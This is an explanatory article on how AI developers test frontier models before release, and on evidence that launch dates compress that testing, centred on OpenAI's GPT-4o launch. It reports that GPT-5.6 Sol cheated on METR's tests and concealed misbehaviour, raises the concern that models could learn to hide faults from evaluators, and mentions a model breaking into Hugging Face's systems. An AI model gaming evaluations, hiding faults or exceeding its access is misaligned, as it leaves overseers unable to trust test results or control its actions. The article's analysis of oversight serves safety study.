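# Compressed safety testing before AI releases, and what it shows about how launch risk is weighed

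## How AI models are tested and approved before release

Companies that develop advanced AI test each new model for safety before releasing it. Testers try to find out whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and whether it misbehaves in ordinary use. Managers read the results and decide whether to launch. Most of this work happens inside the company, on a timetable the company sets.

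Safety testing is compressed when a developer, because of a launch date, gives it less time, effort, coverage or review than its own plan or earlier practice called for. The best-known reported case is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in May 2024. OpenAI had published its procedure for judging the most serious risks five months earlier, so outsiders can compare what the company planned with what it reportedly did.

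### From finished training to launch

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and engineers save copies of it along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, can be run and tested. After the main training run, engineers train the model in shorter rounds to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They normally release the last checkpoint from those rounds to the public.

Testing begins with capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) outlines several. In one, trained biologists write instructions for developing a dangerous agent, some with only a search engine and some with the model as well, and testers compare the success rates. In another, testers measure how much ChatGPT raises people's scores in a hacking contest. To capture the worst case it knew of, OpenAI planned to run such tests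 on models without safeguards, including copies trained further for the particular misuse.

Evaluations of this kind leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. Red teaming, in which people attack the model and try to make it misbehave, is meant to fill that gap. Microsoft, which builds products on OpenAI's models, described the practice in a 2023 paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Its red teamers hide instructions in text that the model will read, or coax it into leaking personal information. Others use the product as an ordinary customer would and note what goes wrong. The testers repeat their rounds because a model's answers vary, and a prompt that fails once may succeed later. Red teaming shows that a failure can happen, and Microsoft runs separate, partly automated measurements over many outputs to learn how common it is.

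Developers also bring in outside testers, who may know more than the staff about a field such as biosecurity and have less at stake in the launch. These testers can test only the version the developer gives them, and only for as long as the developer allows.

Meanwhile, engineers build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, or limiting access to trusted customers. For Bing Chat, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, Microsoft also capped the length of conversations and opened the product to a limited group first. Testers must then test again with the safeguards on, since that is the version people will use.

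The testers write up their findings, an internal body reviews them and makes a recommendation, and senior leadership decides whether to release the model. The company also publishes a model card (OpenAI calls it a system card), which describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and risks. A card can change after launch. For example, OpenAI (2026) added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card on September 22, 2026, after updating some of the tests of whether the model behaves as intended.

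Testers can design their evaluations early and try them on earlier checkpoints, but the final checkpoint does not exist until training ends. Any testing that requires it has to fit between then and the launch. If a company plans six weeks for this testing, but training runs four weeks late and the launch date stays the same, the testers have only two weeks, even though nobody decided to shorten the testing.

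Testers can save some time by relying on results from an earlier checkpoint. But that checkpoint differs slightly from the model that ships, and later training may have added abilities or made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. How much this matters depends on how much training followed, which outsiders can rarely tell.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in May 2024

When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it was using the "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, dated December 18, 2023. The framework covered only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to many people. OpenAI addressed everyday faults, such as biased or invented answers, in its other safety work.

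OpenAI tracked four categories of risk and graded each as low, medium, high or critical. A model could be released only if every category was graded medium or lower.

| Category | Medium: OpenAI could release | High: OpenAI could not release |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for instance by a factor of two | Develops high-value attacks on well-defended systems with no human help |
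| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Gives existing experts real help in creating a known threat | Gives such help to anyone with basic training, or enables an expert to develop a new threat |
| Persuasion | Persuades about as well as a typical newspaper opinion piece | Persuades about as well as a person able to change opinion across a country |
| Model autonomy | Chains actions together and acquires resources, such as rented server space | Carries out open-ended research tasks that bring AI self-improvement significantly closer |

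OpenAI itself called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

OpenAI's in-house Preparedness team kept a scorecard with two grades for each category. The grade for the model without safeguards determined how tightly the company had to protect it from theft. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or lower. If that grade was critical, the company had to stop developing the model, except to make it safer. The team was supposed to repeat its evaluations often enough to catch any real change in ability, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

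The Preparedness team reported monthly to leadership, the board of directors, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel with members from across the company. The advisory group weighed the evidence, and its chair sent each case to leadership with proposed next steps and reasons. The chief executive or a designee made the decision. The board could demand reports and reverse leadership's decisions. In May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board, whose work includes overseeing major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025).

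The advisory group had no veto. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and chair and could act without it, and the company stated that the group could not "filibuster". One advantage of this design was that it left one identifiable person responsible for each launch. But it also meant that a launch could go ahead while the group was still waiting for results.

OpenAI promised to document reports and decisions and make them available to the board and, with redactions, to its staff. It planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to prepare for "the pressures of our business or our culture". Although the company had foreseen that commercial pressure might weaken its procedures, the framework contained no minimum testing period and no instructions for what to do if tests were unfinished by launch day.

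The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium grades and removed persuasion, leaving three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also stopped re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now called flawed, and began to assess each safeguard directly. The advisory group now receives a Capabilities Report and, where a model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report. Leadership's listed duties include accepting any remaining risk. Because it was releasing models more often, OpenAI made automated tests the standard check, with slower "deep dives" by human experts to validate them. It also gave the safety drills lower priority and allowed itself to adjust its safeguards, under stated conditions, if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection.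 Fortune (2025) reported that safety and security experts disagreed about the changes.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a further revision of its safety rules, to cover training as well as deployment, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Part of the background was a case in which test results slowed development. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from recent evaluations that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, then unreleased. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day, and by August 18 it had disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models. Astra was only part of the reason. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts.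 OpenAI formally rated Astra critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and had released the model by September 22.

The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which ran the original tests, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The Deployment Safety Board

Some OpenAI models also went through a joint review by OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft says the two companies set up procedures for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed the board's review before its first release or before it went into further products. For each review, staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. The board reviewed several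 models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the product built on the model.

This is one partner's description of its own procedure, written for a government audience, and it covers how the board was meant to work. But if it is accurate, any launch the board reviewed should have produced documents that neither company wrote for the public.

### What developers had promised

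In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) also made voluntary public commitments to the Biden administration. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would red-team all major public releases of new models, using both their own staff and independent experts. They would give significant attention to weapons, hacking, tool use, self-replication and social harms such as discrimination. For each significant release they would publish a report on the model's safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and adversarial testing results.

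The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the day. The White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A developer could therefore argue that the commitments did not cover a faster or cheaper model of about the same power. The companies also set no deadline for publishing a report. PBS noted at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

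Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out two other gaps that bear directly on the last days before a launch. The companies had not said whether senior people must see the red-team results before deciding to go ahead. They also had not said whether outside experts would get the version about to ship or an earlier one that might still change in training. A company could therefore give outsiders an early checkpoint and launch a later one without breaking its commitment.

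The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, went further. The first sixteen signatories included OpenAI and Microsoft. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the signatories promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to deploy a model they cannot keep below those thresholds. They also agree to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to this work, and to tell the public how they do it, except where disclosure would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Each was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The commitments came about a week after the GPT-4o launch, so they are a fair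 standard only for later releases.

None of the signatories promised a specific number of days of testing, so a developer could keep both sets of commitments with two months of testing or with one week. A shorter test does not prove carelessness. The team may have found a faster method or judged that a small update needed less testing. Leadership may have considered what the missing weeks would have covered and accepted the risk. Or the developer may have run out of time before the release date, as in the example of training that finished four weeks late. Outsiders see only that the model came out on the announced day after less testing than they expected, so they cannot tell whether anyone decided to shorten it.

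## What compressed testing is and what it can miss

How much testing a developer can do in ten days depends on its staff and computing budget. Forty specialists with a large computing budget can do far more than five people, who may not finish their list of tests. Whether ten days is compressed depends on how long the developer had planned to test and how long it spent testing earlier models. Ten days is compressed if the plan was six weeks. If the plan was ten days and earlier models got no more than that, the test isn't compressed, though it may still be too short.

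### Five measures of compression

The easiest measure of testing to find is calendar time, from the day testers receive something close to the final model until the day of release. It can overstate how much testing took place, because testers spend part of that time waiting. For example, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, spent two weeks in November 2025 testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model. METR sent OpenAI questions about the model on November 5 and got answers to the most critical ones five days later.

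The hours testers work and the computing power they can use matter as much as the number of days they have. A model may succeed at a hard task only after many attempts or a long stretch of reasoning. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, warned that low-budget evaluations could lead people to underestimate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). More computing power does not always help much, though. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) on each attempt at a task, and saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million.

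Developers can also skip planned tests. A team that completes thirty of forty planned evaluations before launch loses a quarter of the coverage and perhaps more than a quarter of the value. Developers are most likely to skip slow tests, such as trials with human participants and attempts to retrain the model for misuse, which can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting does not.

Even a complete set of tests is weaker evidence if testers ran it on a different checkpoint from the one the company released. Anthropic tested several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, before launching Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that some did better on chemical and biological tests and others on hacking or autonomy tests. The company therefore considered every snapshot's results, and for many dangerous abilities it reported the highest score. This guards against relying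 on an unusually weak snapshot, but it requires enough time to test more than one.

Finally, someone needs time to read the results. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR finished its work on OpenAI's o1-preview on September 9, 2024, three days before the release. For GPT-5, in August 2025, METR delivered preliminary results six days before the release. OpenAI's reviewers may have had the company's own results much sooner. But if an alarming result arrives three days before a launch, there is rarely time to fix the problem and test again, so managers must either delay the launch or accept the risk.

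Some tests can be shortened without becoming less thorough. For example, a developer can replace a month of manual prompting with software that runs the same attacks overnight. To check whether the software finds what people find, the developer can try both methods on an older model with known flaws.

A staged release also differs from a compressed test. The developer first gives the model to a limited group and can keep testing in the meantime. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Limiting access means fewer people can trigger an undiscovered flaw, but a developer can still compress the testing before a staged release. A late safety report doesn't necessarily indicate compressed testing either, because the company may have finished its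 tests on time.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. OpenAI had previously allowed months, according to Semafor's summary of the story, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and also reported that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

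OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model that OpenAI was about to launch. A person familiar with the testing of o3 told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, someone who knew the GPT-4 tests recalled that the tests had revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. A one-week test of GPT-4 would probably have missed those capabilities.

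OpenAI had planned to test copies of its models trained further for misuse, but according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that it had done so only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, included a result for GPT-4o after such training but none for newer models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice that OpenAI tested checkpoints it went on to develop further.

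OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required the extra training for misuse, and said it followed best practices and documented them openly. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that former staff accused the company of cutting corners and playing down the risk.

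Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but they were anonymous, and the published accounts don't show how many of them described each point. OpenAI's answer about automation could be right for some tests and wrong for others. Software can run thousands of questions through a model in a night, but it can't much shorten a trial in which biologists attempt a long task. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by publishing which tests it ran on GPT-4 over six months and which of those it ran on o3.

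METR, one of several outside groups that tested o3 and o4-mini, had more time than the newspaper's account suggests. In the models' system card, dated April 16, OpenAI (2025) wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days" and used earlier checkpoints. METR put the work at three weeks and described this as short. News coverage at first suggested that METR had less time than with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model, but METR did not mean this, according to a correction reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. In September 2024 it had spent 6 days on o1-preview and 12 on the smaller o1-mini. METR's test of o3 was therefore short, but not compressed compared with those two. Other testers may well have had less than a week.

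### How much time outside evaluators have had

Outside evaluators have rarely had access to models more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The table below shows how much time evaluators had with some models from 2024 to 2026. Besides METR and the UK institute, the evaluators include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and SecureBio, which tests their knowledge of dangerous biology. Most of the figures come from the list by miclchen, who compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the results.

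| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Time for testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
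| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |

The published access times show no steady decline. METR had more time in the summer of 2025 than a year earlier. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models did shrink, from about a week to three working days and then to nothing, but four models is a small sample. Evaluators and developers also leave many access times unpublished, and those could be longer or shorter. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind, and only METR's access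 to GPT-5 came close to that.

The figures are also a poor guide to how long the developers themselves tested. Anthropic, for instance, evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 throughout its training, so the UK institute's three days were a small part of the model's testing.

Mythos 5.1 may not be a case of compressed testing. Anthropic declined to give the UK institute the model before release but did give it to similar American organizations, which led to worries about protectionism. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that people familiar with the decision told the Financial Times it had caused concern in the British government. The model had one fewer tester, but the published accounts do not attribute this to the launch date.

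In the one to three weeks they usually get, testers can often identify only obvious weaknesses, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They can run public benchmarks and try basic attacks, but they usually can't design new tests, build the software that lets a model use tools on a long task, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. With more time they could do all of this, but the company would have to supervise them for longer and might have to delay the launch. The model might also change so much that they test the wrong version. These conclusions rest on testers' reports and earlier research. Giving two teams the same model for different lengths of time would provide better evidence, but the paper doesn't include such a comparison.

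METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a two-week testing period can leave much less usable time. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7, and learned on November 11 that the second was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR shared a preliminary report on November 14, ten days after it first got access and two days after the warning. It collected nearly all of its eventually published results after the warning.

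Apollo Research had access to Claude Opus 4.6 before launch but decided not to give a formal assessment. It expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop. A reader who knows only that Apollo had access could easily assume that it tested the model and found no problems.

### The chance of finding a flaw in time

A simple calculation shows how much a shorter test can miss. Suppose that a model has one serious flaw and that testers would need eight weeks on average to find it. The two months that passed before testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 make this a reasonable figure to try, but it is an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose also that the testers are equally likely to find the flaw in any week, as long as they have not found it yet. The chance that they have found it by week *t* is then

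1 − exp(−*t*/8)

where exp is the exponential function. After one week the chance is about 12%. After 26 weeks, roughly what GPT-4 got, it is about 96%.

The result depends heavily on how hard the flaw is to find:

| Average time needed to find the flaw | Found within 1 week | Found within 3 weeks | Found within 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 39% | 78% | Nearly 100% |
| 8 weeks | 12% | 31% | 96% |
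| 26 weeks | 4% | 11% | 63% |

More effort can make up for some of the lost time. If five times as many people work on the eight-week flaw, or software makes the same people five times as productive, they can do five weeks of testing in one, and the chance of finding the flaw in that week rises to about 46%. This is the best case for OpenAI's argument about automation, and a developer that relied on it would still miss the flaw more than half the time.

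Software engineers have used the same curve for decades. In a 1979 model of software testing, Goel and Okumoto assumed that testers find new faults at a rate proportional to the number still in the program, so discoveries come quickly at first and slow as the faults run out. Engineers can use the model to estimate how many faults remain from the number found so far. If testers find six serious flaws in an AI model in the first week, and flaws take eight weeks to find on average, the AI model started with about 51 and still has about 45.

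An AI developer could do something similar by logging the date testers first see each new kind of failure. If they find as many new kinds in the third week as in the first, they are far from done. A one-week test gives little data for judging whether discoveries are slowing.

All this depends on three assumptions that aren't quite true: testers search at a constant rate, extra testers work independently, and testers know what kind of flaw to look for.

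Some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half take two weeks to find on average and the other half take fourteen, so the overall average is still eight weeks. One week of testing then finds 23% of the flaws, rather than the 12% given by the simple formula, because the easy ones turn up early. But 26 weeks of testing finds only 92%, rather than 96%. The simple formula therefore somewhat underestimates what short tests find, although the flaws they miss are mostly the difficult ones. Preparation, however, reduces what short tests find. If testers need a week to connect their software and adapt their tasks, a one-week test finds nothing and, by the simple formula, a two-week test finds only 12%.

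Extra testers help as much as the formula predicts only if they test different things. Five teams that run the same public benchmark tend to miss the same flaw, and their combined chance of finding it in a week may stay close to 12%.

The biggest problem is a flaw that the tests cannot detect, because the chance of finding it stays close to zero however long the testing lasts. METR (2026) gave an example in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026. The model cheated on tests and concealed misbehavior, mostly in fairly obvious ways. METR found it reassuring that it could see these faults, and wrote that it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. METR argued that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model has fewer faults or is hiding them, which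 an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

### When another week is worth its cost

Testers don't usually know in advance whether a model has a serious flaw. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that it has the eight-week flaw, and they find nothing in the first week of testing. How reassured should they be?

Of 1,000 such models, about 200 would have the flaw, and testers would find it in about 24 of them in the first week. That would leave 976 models with a clean result, of which about 176, or 18%, would still have the flaw. A clean week therefore lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 18%. After 26 clean weeks, it would be about 1%.

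If the testers carry on for a second week, they will find the flaw in about 21 of the 976 models, or roughly 2%. Most second weeks therefore produce nothing, and a manager under pressure to launch may see this as a reason to stop. But the decision also depends on what is at stake. If *L* is the loss that the developer avoids by finding the flaw before launch, and *C* is the cost of a week's delay, the second week pays when

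0.021 × *L* > *C*

or when the loss is more than about 47 times the cost of the delay. If a week's delay costs $20 million, the flaw has to be worth about $940 million to justify it.

A rare catastrophe can reach such figures. Suppose the flaw has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, around the bottom of what OpenAI counted as catastrophic in its first Preparedness Framework. The expected loss is then $1 billion, and the second week is worth a delay costing up to $21 million. All these numbers are invented, but the calculation shows which estimates a developer doing this for real would have to argue about.

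Testing should also stop at some point. After eight clean weeks, another week is worthwhile only if the loss is about 100 times the cost of delay, and after 26 clean weeks it must be nearly 900 times. Dalal and Mallows took this approach in their 1988 paper *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, weighing the cost of more testing against the extra cost of faults that surface after release. If flaws vary in difficulty, as in the example of two and fourteen weeks, the second week is more productive and is worthwhile when the loss is about 31 times the cost of delay.

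The formula also assumes that the developer fixes the flaws it finds. If it fixes only half of them, the loss has to be twice as large to justify the extra week. A flaw that the developer can repair cheaply after launch, before anyone exploits it, justifies less testing beforehand.

*L* and *C* also fall on different people. The developer bears most of the harm from delay, through lost sales or a rival that launches first, while the public would bear much of the damage from a catastrophe. A developer that counts only its own losses will stop testing too early from the public's point of view, even if it calculates correctly.

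Developers do sometimes accept delays. Alongside its two-week training pause in August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. This delayed development rather than extending testing before a release, but it involved the same kind of choice between speed and caution.

### What a clean result can rule out

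The calculations so far cover flaws that testers either find or miss, but many failures happen only occasionally. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request almost every time but sometimes comply. If testers try the request 300 times and see no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%.

If a model passes 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A model that fails at a rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of passing all 300 trials, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

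In the o3 and o4-mini system card, for example, OpenAI reported a perfect score for o3 on extremist propaganda, a category with only 30 prompts. o4-mini refused 28 of the same prompts. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 30 prompts is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 10%.

Automated testing helps here because software may run 30,000 trials in hours, while people would need months. But the rule applies only if the trials are independent and resemble what the model will face after release. Thirty thousand variations on one question are not independent, and the trials may not resemble the prompts of attackers, who look for the unusual one that works.

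### Models expected to be far below danger levels

A developer could object that most new models don't need long tests. A model only slightly better than one that millions of people already use safely is unlikely to have crossed a dangerous threshold, so a quick check may be enough. Charnock and colleagues partly agree, and suggest that evaluators might need only basic access for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

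The stopping calculation also supports the objection. If the chance of the eight-week flaw is 2% instead of 20%, a second week of testing is worthwhile only when the loss from the flaw is at least about 480 times the loss from a week's delay. A developer that tested every small update for six months would occupy testers who could do more good elsewhere.

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example of this argument. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and in line with the earlier trend. METR then extended the trend under pessimistic assumptions and got about 13 hours by April 2026. That was below the level at which it thought a model could automate AI research or survive on its own outside human control, so METR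 concluded after two weeks that these risks were low. It did not examine other risks, such as misuse for biological weapons, and it relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI.

Compressed testing is weakest at showing how far below the danger level a model is. Trends from earlier models sometimes break, as in April 2025, when METR found that o3 and o4-mini had surpassed its projections. When METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini, it found no abilities beyond those of the best public models but could not confidently set an upper limit, so the short test left unknown how far below the danger level the models were.

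The margin also has to last after testing ends. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for "headroom" in case, in the months after testing, customers modify a model or thieves steal and improve it. The developer concedes that these effects are very difficult to estimate.

The margin has been narrowing. Anthropic could easily rule out its next danger level for automated AI research if a model scored below certain cutoffs, but by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company still ruled that level out, based mainly on staff impressions of the model and an employee survey. The argument for a quick check no longer works when a model is this close to a threshold, because a small measurement error could change the answer.

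Four months later, METR could hardly measure the margin. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure reliable. It still judged that the model was not significantly more capable than other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI had supplied.

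## The GPT-4o launch of May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. The model matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, ran much faster and cost developers half as much. It could also take in and produce speech, although at first OpenAI let it answer only in text. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risk into one week. Families who blame GPT-4o for deaths and mental breakdowns have since cited the launch in their lawsuits.

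Most of what outsiders know comes from that newspaper report (also carried by the Sun Journal), OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and court complaints. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* gives the fullest account of the plaintiffs' case about the launch. The law firm filed it for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. In the timeline below, "documented" means OpenAI published the information itself, "reported" means it comes from press reports, and "alleged" means plaintiffs claim it in court and have not yet proved it.

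| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI issues the beta version of its Preparedness Framework | Documented |
| Early March 2024 | Outside red teamers start work on early checkpoints | Documented |
| Spring 2024 | Chief executive Sam Altman learns that Google will present a new model on May 14 and moves GPT-4o forward from later in the year | Alleged |
| April 2024 | The Preparedness team and company leaders, including technology chief Mira Murati, agree on a fallback plan | Reported, anonymous source |
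| A few weeks before launch | The team starts dry runs of its tests | Reported, anonymous source |
| Before launch, no exact date | The team warns the Safety Advisory Group that it will have little time | Reported, anonymous source |
| Before testing began | OpenAI invites staff to a party for GPT-4o | Reported, anonymous sources |
| Before launch, no exact date | The team runs its evaluations in a single week | Reported, anonymous sources on both sides |
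| Before launch, no exact date | Safety staff demand more time for red teaming and Altman overrules them | Alleged |
| May 8, 2024 | OpenAI drops a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss suicide | Alleged |
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o with text output | Documented |
| Days after launch | Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, resigns and criticizes OpenAI's safety culture | Reported, named source |
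| After launch | METR and Apollo Research test the model | Documented |
| Late June 2024 | The main period of outside red teaming ends | Documented |
| July 2024 | OpenAI promises more time for future tests | Reported, named source |
| August 8, 2024 | OpenAI publishes the system card | Documented |

The documented entries about testing all come from OpenAI's own account, the system card it published 87 days after the launch.

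### A single week of tests

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that safety team members had felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release.

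These employees expected GPT-4o to pass its safety tests and did not think it would cause a catastrophe. Many were dismayed that OpenAI had promoted its new testing procedure and then treated it as an afterthought, and some complained about the schedule at the time.

A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. He also described a fallback plan that the critics had not mentioned. He said that in April, when the team realized time would be tight, he and company leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

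The team then rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to review the results. Even so, the representative told the newspaper, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognized that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some audio and visual features to continue its safety work. She also said OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future, but the Post did not report how much. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3.

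The two sides therefore agree about the week but disagree about whether it was enough. Neither says how long OpenAI had planned to test, and there was no earlier launch of this size under the framework to compare with. Even so, the representative's own words make it hard to deny that the testing was compressed, since a team with as much time as it had planned for would not have called its schedule squeezed, warned its reviewers to expect a rush and promised not to repeat it.

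The party is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies book events in advance, and the staff who complained also expected the model to pass. Under the fallback plan, OpenAI would have had some version of GPT-4o to celebrate even if the tests had gone badly. The invitation still suggests that managers considered a postponement unlikely.

### What OpenAI's system card adds

OpenAI reported results in all four of the framework's risk categories. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed them and recommended these grades:

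| Category | Main tests | Results | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 hacking-contest tasks, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, no college tasks and 1% of professional tasks | Low |
| Biological threats | Experts and novices answered questions with the internet, GPT-4o or a copy trained not to refuse; separate automated questions | 69% on automated questions about practical laboratory knowledge | Low |
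| Persuasion | Text and voice compared with human persuaders on political topics | Text beat professional writers in 3 of 12 comparisons; voice was less persuasive than people | Medium for text, low for voice |
| Model autonomy | Tasks a model would need to copy itself, improve itself or acquire resources | No successes in 100 trials of self-replication tasks, though it completed some steps | Low |

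The highest grade in any category sets the overall one, so GPT-4o came out as medium, low enough for release.

OpenAI wrote only this about the timing of its evaluations: it had run them throughout training and development, "including a final sweep before model launch." It gave no dates for the sweep and did not identify the checkpoint. If the sweep was the week of testing that the Post described, the two accounts are consistent. The team would have tested earlier versions during training and then hurried through the final one. The system card does not mention that anyone found the schedule too short.

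Some of the tests in the card can't have taken place entirely within that week. For the voice persuasion study, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and questioned participants again a week later. It didn't need to finish this study before May 13 because it wasn't releasing the voice feature yet. This supports Held's statement that OpenAI held features back, and it means the card can't be used as a list of the tests the team completed before the launch.

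The outside red teaming also lasted much longer than a week. More than 100 people, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked on successive versions from early March to late June:

- In the first phase, 10 people tried early checkpoints that were still in development, with one question and one answer at a time.
- In the second, 30 people tested checkpoints with early safeguards and could hold longer conversations.
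- In the third, 65 people tested improved safeguards on later checkpoints and possible release versions.
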